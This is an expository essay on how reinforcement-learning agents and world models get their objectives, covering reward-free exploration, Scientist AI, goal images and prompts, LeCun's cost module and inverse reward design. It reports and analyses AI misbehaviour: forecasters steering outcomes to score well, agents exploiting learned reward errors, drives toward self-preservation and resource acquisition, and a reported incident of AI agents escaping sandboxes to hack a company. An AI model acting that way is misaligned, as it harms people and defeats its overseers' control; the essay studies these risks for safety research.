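If predictions don't depend on the reward, an agent should be able to learn about an environment before anyone has chosen a task. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) proves that this is possible in environments with a finite number of states. The agent first explores without any reward and records what happens. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function that an adversary may have designed, and has to compute a nearly optimal policy from its recordings.

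To explore, the algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in a given state at a given time step, and does this for every state and time step. An ordinary reinforcement learning method finds policies that get there. The agent then repeatedly runs randomly chosen policies from this collection and estimates the transition rule from the results. After that, it can plan for any number of reward functions without collecting more data.

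This generality requires more episodes. If S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted shortfall from the best possible return, the number of episodes needed grows as S²A/ε², multiplied by a power of the episode's length. With a reward known in advance, it grows as SA/ε². Jin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of S. This is roughly because an agent with a known reward only has to estimate the average value of what follows an action, while an agent without one has to estimate the probability of every next state. With 1,000 states, and ignoring the other factors, exploring without a reward would take fewer episodes than learning each task separately only if there were more than about 1,000 tasks.

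Exploration still has an objective, because temporary rewards tell the agent where to go. Jin and colleagues chose these rewards to cover the environment without specifying the eventual task. Their guarantee also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which lets the algorithm neglect states that no policy is likely to reach. One of their examples is a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million attempts. If that state were a kitchen fire, the owner might want a penalty far outside the permitted range. Rescaling the rewards to fit a penalty 100 times as large would require an ε 100 times smaller for the same absolute error, and so about 10,000 times as many episodes. An agent can explore without a particular reward function, but it helps to know how bad the worst outcome could be.

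Most real environments have too many states to list, and reward-free exploration can then take many more episodes. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives an efficient algorithm for environments whose transitions have a simple linear form. It also cites an earlier proof that if only the optimal action values are linear, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

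Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to remove the planning stage as well. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the goal as optimal performance on any reward function supplied at test time, with no further training or planning. In the version that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the agent learns from a static, reward-free dataset of states, actions and next states and can't interact with the environment.

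A leading method uses forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021. Instead of the next state, it predicts long-run visits. Let M(s, a, s⁺) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s⁺ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a certain policy. Two networks approximate M. The forward network F takes the state, the action and a list of numbers z that identifies the policy, and the backward network B takes the state s⁺. Each outputs a list as long as z, and training makes

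M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ ρ(s⁺) × [F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)]

Here ρ(s⁺) is the share of s⁺ in the recordings, and the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. When a reward function R arrives, the agent computes

z = average of R(s⁺)B(s⁺) over the recorded states

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s⁺)R(s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z

It then takes the action with the highest Q. The sum is again rewards times visits, but the networks have learned the visits in advance. If the reward is 1 whenever the cup is on the shelf, z is proportional to the average of B over the recorded states where the cup is on the shelf. An owner who prefers the dishwasher averages B over the states where the cup is there instead, and neither network changes.

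"Without a reward" needs some qualification here too. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free". Training tries out many values of z, and each value amounts to an invented reward function that the matching policy learns to maximise. None of these has to be the owner's reward function. A short z also can't represent every reward function exactly. According to *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on a static dataset can introduce errors for actions outside the recorded data. The choice of data also matters, and *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) notes that the data has mostly come from exploration policies with an intrinsic reward.

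### From goals to models

The discussion so far has started with a model and then added a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts with goals instead, and proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of them, one can reconstruct the environment's transition rule from the agent's policy. The proof applies however engineers built or trained the agent, even if it never had an explicit world model.

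The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and watch which one it pursues. Suppose the cup robot has to grasp and lift the full cup ten times, putting it back on the table and refilling it as necessary. It can aim for at most r successes or for more than r. It can't affect the outcome of a grasp, so it should pick the more likely goal. If a grasp succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of at most 7 successes is 32% and the chance of at most 8 is 62%. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 8. An observer who sees only this switch can work out that the probability of success is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 grasps, a switch at r = 80 would narrow the range to between 0.794 and 0.804.

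The theorem also covers imperfect agents. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the reconstructed probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.8, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.06. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one, but on goals with 1,000 parts, would reveal the probability about as accurately. By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

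The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a kitchen where cups can break permanently. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, for which the estimates are less accurate, and to agents that can only partly observe their environments. It also gives a case where recovery fails because every state looks the same to the agent, so the best policies may not depend on the transition probabilities.

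It would be a mistake to read the theorem as showing that a world model contains goals. Richens and colleagues set their result beside two older problems, each of which uses two of the three elements to find the third:

| Known | To be found | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Model and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goals and policy | Model | Richens and colleagues' theorem |

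In the theorem, the agent receives a new goal for each test, and many of the goals are opposites, such as "at most 8" and "more than 8". The agent reveals the transitions because it will pursue either goal in a pair, and the reconstructed model does not record which goals the agent received.

Even a model and a policy together don't fully determine the goal. Suppose a robot has the cup's transition model and always grasps. Its reward for a shelved cup is x, its penalty for a spill is y and its penalty for each step is c. If grasping is strictly better than both pushing and waiting, then 0.3x + 0.25y is greater than c, and 0.8x is greater than 0.05y + c. Infinitely many combinations of x, y and c satisfy both inequalities, and an observer with only the model wouldn't have even these constraints. Richens and colleagues cite a result that optimal policies in several environments are needed to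 fully determine a reward function.

### Rewards and people as things to predict

A world model can learn to predict reward like any other signal, but predicting reward doesn't make an agent seek it. If a robot's recordings include a number called "reward", the model can learn to predict that number along with the camera image. Jin and colleagues point out that this is usually the easy part, because thorough exploration provides enough data to learn the reward as well. The recordings might also include the robot's battery level and the temperature of the kitchen, and a model could predict all three equally well. An engineer has to write an algorithm that makes one of these numbers as large as possible. DreamerV3's reward predictor, for example, could equally be used to train an actor to lower the return.

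People are part of the world, so a good world model includes what they want, which is useful. A model of the household could predict that a spill will annoy the owner and that a shattered cup will please the product tester, but something other than the model would have to decide whose preference counts. Even if everyone in the house agreed, the robot would still need a rule to do what they wanted rather than the opposite.

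The objection has more force against models that imitate people than against models that describe them. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model trained only on human text isn't goal-directed, but a program can put a goal in the prompt and carry out the actions described in the model's output. The goal guides those actions because the output is a sample of what a person with that goal might write. The model may also acquire drives that nobody asked for, such as self-preservation. The ranking still comes from outside the prediction loss, from the people who wrote the training text and whoever wrote the prompt, but engineers may not have chosen it deliberately.

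The predictions of a model of the transitions themselves are compatible with every reward function. Value-equivalent models such as MuZero's are an exception. The reward shapes what information they keep, so their predictions are not usefully compatible with every reward function. Even in MuZero, though, prediction doesn't produce the ranking, because the designers had to supply the rewards before training could start.

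### When a forecast changes the outcome

The hardest objection concerns predictors whose outputs affect the world. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the published probability is 10%, most customers leave their money in the bank, and the true probability is 10%. If it is 99%, they withdraw their money, and the true probability is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected logarithmic loss is 0.33 for the first and 0.06 for the second, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. If engineers train the forecaster on the results of its own published forecasts, they will reward it for causing the bank to fail.

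In this situation, minimising the prediction loss does rank outcomes, even though nobody wrote a reward function. The premise about prediction loss therefore holds only if the predictions don't influence the training data used to score them. A model trained on a fixed set of recordings meets this condition because its predictions can't change the recordings.

Bengio and colleagues build Scientist AI, their proposal for a model without a task objective, around this condition. In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an "inference machine" uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. To deal with self-fulfilling forecasts, the system can make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. That would give a single answer about the bank, but the answer might be wrong if customers read the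 forecast.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a "Predictor" on statements that record who claimed what. "Anna wrote that this cup can't break" would go into the data as a fact about Anna, and the Predictor would estimate separately whether the cup can break. It should likewise treat wishes as evidence about people. *AI Safety* (2026), which recommends the design as part of a larger system of controls, describes this as a way to assess people's goals without adopting them. Events after the Predictor's release must not affect its current training or the choice between versions of it, though they can enter the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

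This rule doesn't give a unique forecast when several would come true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor outputs a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a move to the right, that becomes the true probability. By outputting 3/4 below +5 and 1/4 above it, the Predictor could steer the counter towards +5 without ever making a false prediction. The 2026 paper rules this out with a symmetry condition, under which any pull to the right at a position such as +3 must match an equal pull to the left at −3. A Predictor that meets the condition can't steer the counter to +5 from both sides, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer it to 0.

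Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to separate software with explicit rules that people can inspect, such as a preference for the forecast that is less likely to lead to harm. A "guardrail" also compares the probability of harm with and without each answer. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 1% chance of harm without the answer and 3% with it. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by about 1.1, from −4.6 to −3.5, and the guardrail withholds the answer if the rise reaches a set threshold. Designers have to choose the threshold and define harm. Bengio and colleagues call defining harm a very difficult normative decision that people should make.

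Anyone who uses Scientist AI to allow or block actions needs a ranking of their consequences. Scientist AI's advantage would be that this ranking is visible and separate from its predictions, but the separation would be easy to undo. The 2025 paper warns that a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carry out the answers.

The case for the design is still theoretical. The 2026 paper proves that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but neither has been measured yet. They also list requirements for converting texts into suitable statements, but don't provide a finished algorithm.

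### Hume and Bostrom

The argument resembles a remark by David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observed that writers on morality pass from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. A transition rule is a claim about what is, and no reward function follows from it. But Hume's point concerns morality, and many philosophers read it as a claim that no set of facts can logically imply a moral conclusion. The argument about world models is less general. It would hold even if there were moral facts and a model could predict them, because a robot would still need a rule that made it act on those facts. Bengio and colleagues also avoid taking a side on whether there are moral facts. In their 2026 design, "someone said that torture is wrong" is a factual statement whatever the status of moral claims, and they don't guarantee that the Predictor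 would find the moral truth if there is one.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. The same transition model is compatible with every reward function, which supports the thesis but doesn't prove it, since an agent also has to learn the model, represent the goal and keep pursuing it. Training like MuZero's shows that knowledge and goals can depend on each other in practice. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and neither it nor the compatibility of models with reward functions implies that all goals are equally likely to emerge from training.

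Predictions can also show that some states are useful for many different goals. An unbroken cup suits an owner who wants to put it on the shelf or in the dishwasher, though it is of no use to the product tester. In the same 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to share intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. A world model could help an agent discover these intermediate goals, but the agent would have a reason to pursue them only if it already had a final goal.

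## How designers supply the objective in current systems

In current systems, people supply the final goal but seldom write down everything they want. They choose a game score, take a photograph, type a sentence or rate clips, and software converts this into a number for each predicted outcome. The conversion can lose part of what they want, and some goals can't be written as a sum of rewards.

### Goals that fit into a reward

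Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) or between lotteries over histories. The preference doesn't refer to any environment. The environment only limits which histories can happen.

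A reward function that depends only on the latest step can represent such a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four come from expected utility theory. The preference must compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C (transitivity). Mixing the same third lottery into both options can't reverse their order (independence). If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity).

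These four axioms give every whole history a utility, but they don't split it into rewards for single steps. For that, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The utility of a history h with t in front is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

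This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The preference determines the discount, so a designer who picks γ to make training easier may be changing the goal.

Ordinary preferences can violate these axioms. Suppose an owner wants the robot to shelve as many cups as possible while keeping the chance of a spill at or below 10%. Plan A shelves 5 cups with a 10% chance of a spill, and plan B shelves 8 with a 20% chance. The owner prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin. On heads, it follows a careful plan that shelves 5 cups and never spills, and on tails, it follows A or B. Using A gives an average of 5 cups and a 5% chance of a spill. Using B gives an average of 6.5 cups and a 10% chance, which is within the limit, so the owner now prefers B. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function can represent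 the owner's preferences. A fixed penalty for each spill might have the same effect as the limit in one kitchen, but another kitchen would need a different penalty.

Abel and colleagues (2021) found even simpler tasks that no such reward can express. Suppose the robot packs two cups, one after the other, and the owner wants both handles to point the same way, whether left or right. The reward depends only on the present cup and action, and the state doesn't record how the first cup was facing. Let x be the reward for the first cup and y the reward for the second:

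Acceptable: x_left + y_left, and x_right + y_right

Unacceptable: x_left + y_right, and x_right + y_left

Both lines add up to the same total, so the two acceptable policies can't both beat the two unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues' example, in which the agent must take different actions in two states, fails for a similar reason. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom, and the remedy is to add the direction of the first handle to the state. Another counterexample requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal, because policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories.

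The theorem also covers the usual case in engineering, where the goal is the designer's and the agent only receives rewards. The designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, an owner who drinks from the cup might notice a hairline crack that the robot's camera missed, and could give the robot a low reward. But no owner is present in an imagined rollout, so software has to estimate the reward from the world model's predictions.

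### A score from the environment

In Dreamer and MuZero, the model's reward head learns to predict a reward that usually comes from the environment's own program, such as a game's score or, for Dreamer 4, a log of game events. The program applies a clear rule consistently, but the reward can only reflect what someone has built a way to measure.

A reward head can be misleading even when it is trained on correct rewards. Suppose an intact cup on the shelf earns 10 and a cracked one −20, and one shelved cup in ten is cracked. If the latent state doesn't encode cracks, the reward head's best prediction for every shelved cup is the average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. A policy trained in imagination may then find a faster, rougher way to shelve cups. If this cracks four cups in ten, the true average falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, but the reward head still predicts 7.

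### A photograph of the goal

V-JEPA 2-AC needs no reward labels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A person specifies the task with a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent state z_goal, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted latent state ẑ has the lowest cost:

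cost = sum of |ẑ − z_goal| over all components

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It reached the position in the photograph every time. On average, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, did so in 15% and 10% of trials. The researchers ran only a small number of trials. Choosing an action took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes when they planned with NVIDIA's Cosmos video model.

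To have the arm move an object, a person supplied three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The first two were probably needed because the distance to the last photograph is a poor guide early on. To fetch a cup, the arm may first have to move away from where it will finish, which increases that distance. The person therefore had to specify part of the route as well as the result.

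A photograph also specifies details that nobody cares about. The cost covers everything the encoder registers, so a plan can lower it by matching the position of the arm or a napkin as well as that of the cup. Daylight that the robot can't change adds roughly the same amount to every plan's cost, so it has little effect on which plan is chosen. But if the robot can reach the napkin, the planner has to trade off matching the napkin's position against matching the cup's. A photograph of an opaque mug on a shelf doesn't show whether the tea is still in it, and a photograph can't express an instruction such as "any shelf except the top one".

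### A prompt in words or video

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) lets a person specify the task with a sentence or a short video. It combines a world model with a video-language model, which gives similar codes to a clip and a sentence describing it. A network called the connector learns to turn a clip's code into the sequence of latent states that the world model would use for the same events. A second network, the aligner, corrects for the remaining differences between sentence codes and clip codes. Neither network needs captioned recordings from the agent's own environment.

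Given the prompt "walk forward", the system produces a target sequence of latent states. An actor then trains in imagination, and its reward at each step is the cosine similarity between its own latent state s and the target s*:

r = (s · s*) / (‖s‖ ‖s*‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Once the world model and the connecting networks are trained, the actor can learn a new task without further data. Mazzaglia and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking bodies and a kitchen robot, where it learned a range of behaviours from prompts alone.

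The system has to fill in everything the prompt leaves out, such as how fast to walk. It can also choose a wrong target, because the video-language model learned its associations from other video and the world model can represent only behaviour close to the recordings it was trained on. An agent can take the right steps half a stride late, so the method has to align the agent's behaviour with the target in time before comparing them. The world model can decode the target into a video, which lets a person check what target the system chose for the prompt before the agent's training begins.

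### A judge that watches imagined frames

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, also start from an instruction in words, but they use a general vision-language model to score the result. A person supplies a starting image and a sentence such as "put the eggplant into the blue sink". A vision-language-action policy then acts inside a video world model for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores the generated frames 1 if they show the completed task and 0 if they don't.

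For each task, the policy makes eight attempts, and training compares them with one another. If r is the reward of an attempt, μ the average of the group and σ its standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.5. The judge's mistakes therefore matter most on hard tasks, where wrongly passing one attempt and failing the other seven produces the strongest push towards the wrong behaviour. When all eight get the same score, the method discards the group because there is no difference to learn from.

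Sharma and colleagues tested the trained policies on a real arm, in repeated groups of ten trials. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation with imagined successes added | Practice in a hand-written simulator | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Eggplant into the sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
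| Eggplant into the basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

The second column of results is for a policy trained to imitate imagined attempts that a vision-language model had judged successful. This policy did far worse than World-Gymnast on the eggplant tasks, so the vision-language model's judgments seem more useful as rewards than as a filter.

The comparison with the hand-written simulator is harder to interpret because the two policies had different training tasks and rewards. The policy trained in the simulator practised on digital copies of the test scenes, while World-Gymnast's training set excluded these tasks, which makes World-Gymnast's lead more impressive. But the starting policy completed most tasks in the simulator so rarely that a yes-or-no reward gave it nothing to learn from, so the researchers added up partial rewards for each step instead. Some of the difference in results may come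 from that reward rather than the simulator's physics.

With this method, the vision-language model determines what counts as finishing the task. The instruction doesn't specify whether an eggplant balanced on the rim of the sink is in the sink, or whether the robot may knock over a glass on the way. Those judgments depend on how the vision-language model was trained, so replacing the model could change the task even if the instruction stays the same. The vision-language model also evaluates only frames generated by the world model. If the world model shows a successful grasp where a real gripper would miss, as Liu and colleagues found that video models often do, even a perfectly accurate vision-language model will reward it.

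### People rating imagined behaviour

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) present ReQueST, a method that learns the objective from human ratings. They first fit a world model to recordings of random or clumsy behaviour. The model generates imagined clips, and a person labels the steps in them as good, unsafe or neutral. They train several copies of a reward model on the labels, and an agent then uses the reward model to choose its actions.

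Since ratings take time, the system searches for clips that are worth rating. It looks for the clip τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the clip's probability under the world model and J measures how informative a rating would be. If λ is too small, the search produces clips of impossible events, and if λ is too large, it produces ordinary clips from which the reward model learns little. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. They favour clips with a high predicted reward, clips with a low one, clips on which the copies of the reward model disagree, and clips unlike any the person has rated.

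Searching for high predicted rewards can expose mistakes in the reward model and help designers catch some cases of reward hacking early. Suppose the model has learned to detect a cup-shaped object on the shelf and assigns the highest reward to a cup lying on its side in a pool of tea. The search will tend to find this scene, and the person can give it a low rating before any robot acts on the error.

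Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on tasks including navigation and a car-racing game. Their reward models worked better than those of earlier methods when the agent started in new situations. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) later tested ReQueST with real people, using a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples near a cliff. Agents trained with ReQueST behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

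However, people can rate only what the world model can generate, so ReQueST usually still depends on recordings of spills or near-spills. The person may also accurately rate a clip that the model predicted wrongly, such as one in which the tea stays in a tilted cup.

### LeCun's hard-wired cost

Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture that puts the objective in a separate module. Brown University (2026) quotes him defining a world model in the narrow sense, which excludes preferences, so those have to come from elsewhere in the agent.

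Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the six modules. Perception estimates the present state, the world model predicts the results of proposed actions, and the actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. The cost module outputs one number, which LeCun calls the agent's discomfort.

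This number has two parts. Engineers hard-wire the first, the intrinsic cost, and training can't change it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) suggests terms such as low battery charge, excessive force on a limb and closeness to fire. For a legged robot, standing up could lower the cost. Social terms could lower it when people nearby are happy and raise it when they are in pain. The second part is a trainable critic that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, much as Dreamer's critic predicts the return. In slides from the same year, LeCun (2022) adds that the critic implements subgoals.

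Wollowski's (2024) summary of LeCun's paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes his aim of machines driven by "intrinsic objectives" instead of external rewards. "Intrinsic" here means that the objectives are inside the agent. Engineers still write them, so the goal is the designer's in the sense used by Bowling and colleagues.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2024) divides the objective in another way. A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives are immutable terms for safety. On the simplest reading, the agent looks for actions that minimise

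C_task(s_T) + Σ C_guard(s_t)

The task cost applies to the final state s_T, and the guardrail cost to every state on the way. For the cup robot, C_task could be the distance from the cup to the shelf, and C_guard could be high whenever the arm moves fast near a person. V-JEPA 2-AC implements the task cost as a distance in latent space.

Like other planners, such an agent could switch to a new task cost at its next decision, and the guardrails would apply even to tasks introduced after training. LeCun contrasts this safety "by design" with fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model's behaviour with further training examples. The argument is good, but it depends on both the predictions and the costs being right.

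In his April slides, LeCun (2026) also leaves open how strict a guardrail is. If the agent adds up the costs, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a violation. But he describes an agent that accomplishes a task "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a limit that no gain can outweigh. Such a limit would violate the continuity axiom, because the owner would rather have the robot do nothing than accept even the smallest chance of a violation. It would also be hard to use, because a robot whose model gives every movement at least a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone would never move. Engineers would therefore have to decide what level of risk to tolerate.

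### Byrnes's objection and LeCun's answers

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. He accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to capable AI but doubts that the AI would be controllable or kind.

Byrnes begins with the drives that LeCun mentions. An agent that wants a full battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it thinks people might not recharge it. An agent that avoids pain or seeks novelty has similar reasons to gain control over its situation. Byrnes argues that removing these three drives wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and because even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives a capable agent a reason to acquire resources and stay switched on.

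The social terms are supposed to counteract such motives. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes works out a possible version. People label video frames for signs of joy, pain and praise, and engineers train a network to predict the labels, then freeze it inside the cost module. The module might then give an excellent score to a scene of people tied to beds, constantly supplied with heroin and full of praise for the machine. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike the labelled frames, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Both will make mistakes, and an agent that searches for low costs will tend to find those mistakes. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent edits films of happy people until a strange texture produces an extremely good score.

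The heroin example depends on Byrnes's reconstruction, as he acknowledges, and LeCun may have had something better in mind. The point about search applies to any learned cost that is sometimes wrong. Hard-wiring doesn't remove the problem and may add another, because the cost module reads states produced by networks that keep learning. If the code for "person in pain" changes during training, a frozen function of that code no longer measures pain. Engineers could freeze the encoder too, but then the agent couldn't learn to recognise anything new.

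*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections. Byrnes thinks researchers should stop working on such a design until they have solved the problem, as he would expect of anyone engineering a new intelligent species.

In his 2024 slides, LeCun expects people to solve the alignment problem through trial and error, with tests in sandboxed systems. He compares writing objectives to making laws, which he calls a familiar way of designing objectives "for human and superhuman entities". He thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that people will design the goals and guardrails. In the same slides, he lists learned cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. His disagreement with Byrnes is mostly about whether ordinary engineering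 will be enough.

The comparison with law is only partly reassuring. Legislators rely on judges to interpret a badly worded law and can amend it after someone finds a loophole, but a planner applies a cost function exactly as written. Engineers can correct the function in the next version, which is a reasonable plan for a robot arm whose mistakes are visible and do little harm. Byrnes is concerned with agents capable enough that people might not get to release a next version.

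LeCun has kept to his position since he left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes the company as aiming for systems that are "controllable and safe". Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the company's models are meant to predict consequences and choose the best actions. In LeCun's architecture, the best actions are those that minimize a cost function.

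*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's comments in October 2026 on recent incidents with AI agents, including the one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes. The incidents show that trial and error in sandboxes requires sandboxes that contain the agents. LeCun also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, their instructions left out something that the people in charge cared about, which is a mild form of the problem Byrnes describes.

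### Choices outside the reward function

Designers also shape the task through settings that look like technical details, such as the discount and the horizon. The brisk and careful policies for the cup showed the effect of the discount. The horizon matters because, for example, World-Gymnast scores at most 40 imagined steps. A policy therefore can't earn a reward for a task that takes 60 steps, and it loses no reward if an eggplant rolls out of the basket at step 41.

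The rule for ending an episode can change which behavior earns the most reward, even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose the cup robot gets its original rewards of +10 for a shelved cup, −20 for a spill and −1 per step, but now the cup is 35 steps from the shelf. Carrying it there earns 10 − 35 = −25. If a spill ends the episode, knocking the cup over at the first step earns −20 − 1 = −21, which is better. If the episode continues after a spill until step 40, knocking the cup over earns −20 − 40 = −60, so carrying it is better.

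Many systems also keep the policy close to recorded behaviour. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a clone of the human demonstrators. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

π_clone(a) × exp(R(a) / β)

Some systems train a policy with a KL penalty, weighted by β, for departing from a clone of the demonstrators' behaviour. If the clone grasps 90% of the time and pushes 10%, and pushing earns 1 point more than grasping, a β of 1 gives a policy that pushes only 23% of the time. With β at 0.3, it pushes 76% of the time. The demonstrators' habits are therefore part of the objective, and β sets how much they count. Dreamer 4 has such a penalty, while Sharma and colleagues dropped it from World-Gymnast to help the policy explore. V-JEPA 2-AC limits each movement to about 13 centimetres because its training data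 contained few larger ones. These restrictions often protect the agent from errors in its model, but they also exclude good solutions that are missing from the recorded data.

### A written reward as evidence

Given how many ways there are to misstate a goal, it may be unwise for an agent to take its reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that it should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers write rewards which produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

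P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces there)

Here β measures the designer's skill. With Bayes' rule, the agent can work backwards from the written reward to a distribution over true ones.

Suppose the cup robot can cross a room in four steps by a route that knocks over a vase, or in six steps by going around it. The written reward gives 10 for delivering the cup and −1 per step, so the short route earns 6 and the long one 4. It has no term for vases. The owner either doesn't mind a broken vase or would count it as −20, in which case the short route is worth −14. Before reading the reward, the robot treats these two possibilities as equally likely.

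If the designer tested the reward in a room with a vase, the lack of a penalty for breaking it is evidence that the designer doesn't mind. A designer who minded would have seen the vase break and added a penalty. If β is 0.5 and the designer can add either a penalty of 20 or none, the chance of adding none is about 73% for a designer who doesn't mind and 0.01% for one who does. The probability that the designer minds therefore falls from one half to about 1 in 6,000, and the robot can take the short route.

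If the test room had no vase, a penalty would have made no difference there, so its absence is not evidence about whether the owner minds, and the probability that the owner does stays at one half. In a new room with a vase, the short route has an expected return of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−14) = −4, so the robot goes around. It would go around whenever the probability that the owner minds was above 10%.

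Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds where the designer had planned for grass and dirt but not for lava. An agent that took the written reward literally crossed the lava when that was shorter. Their agent sampled several possible true rewards, planned for the worst of them and mostly avoided the lava. The same reasoning could apply when the goal is given as a photograph or a prompt. For example, if the owner photographed the cup beside a napkin only because the napkin happened to be there, the napkin's position is weak evidence of what the owner wants.

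An agent that plans for the worst case can be too cautious, because almost anything new might be bad. The agent also needs to know which environments the designer had in mind, and its latent state has to represent the vase. It needs a prior over what an owner might care about, which a designer also has to supply. If that prior assigns zero probability to vases mattering, the agent will break the vase, whatever it infers from the written reward.

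## Whether an agent can supply its own objective

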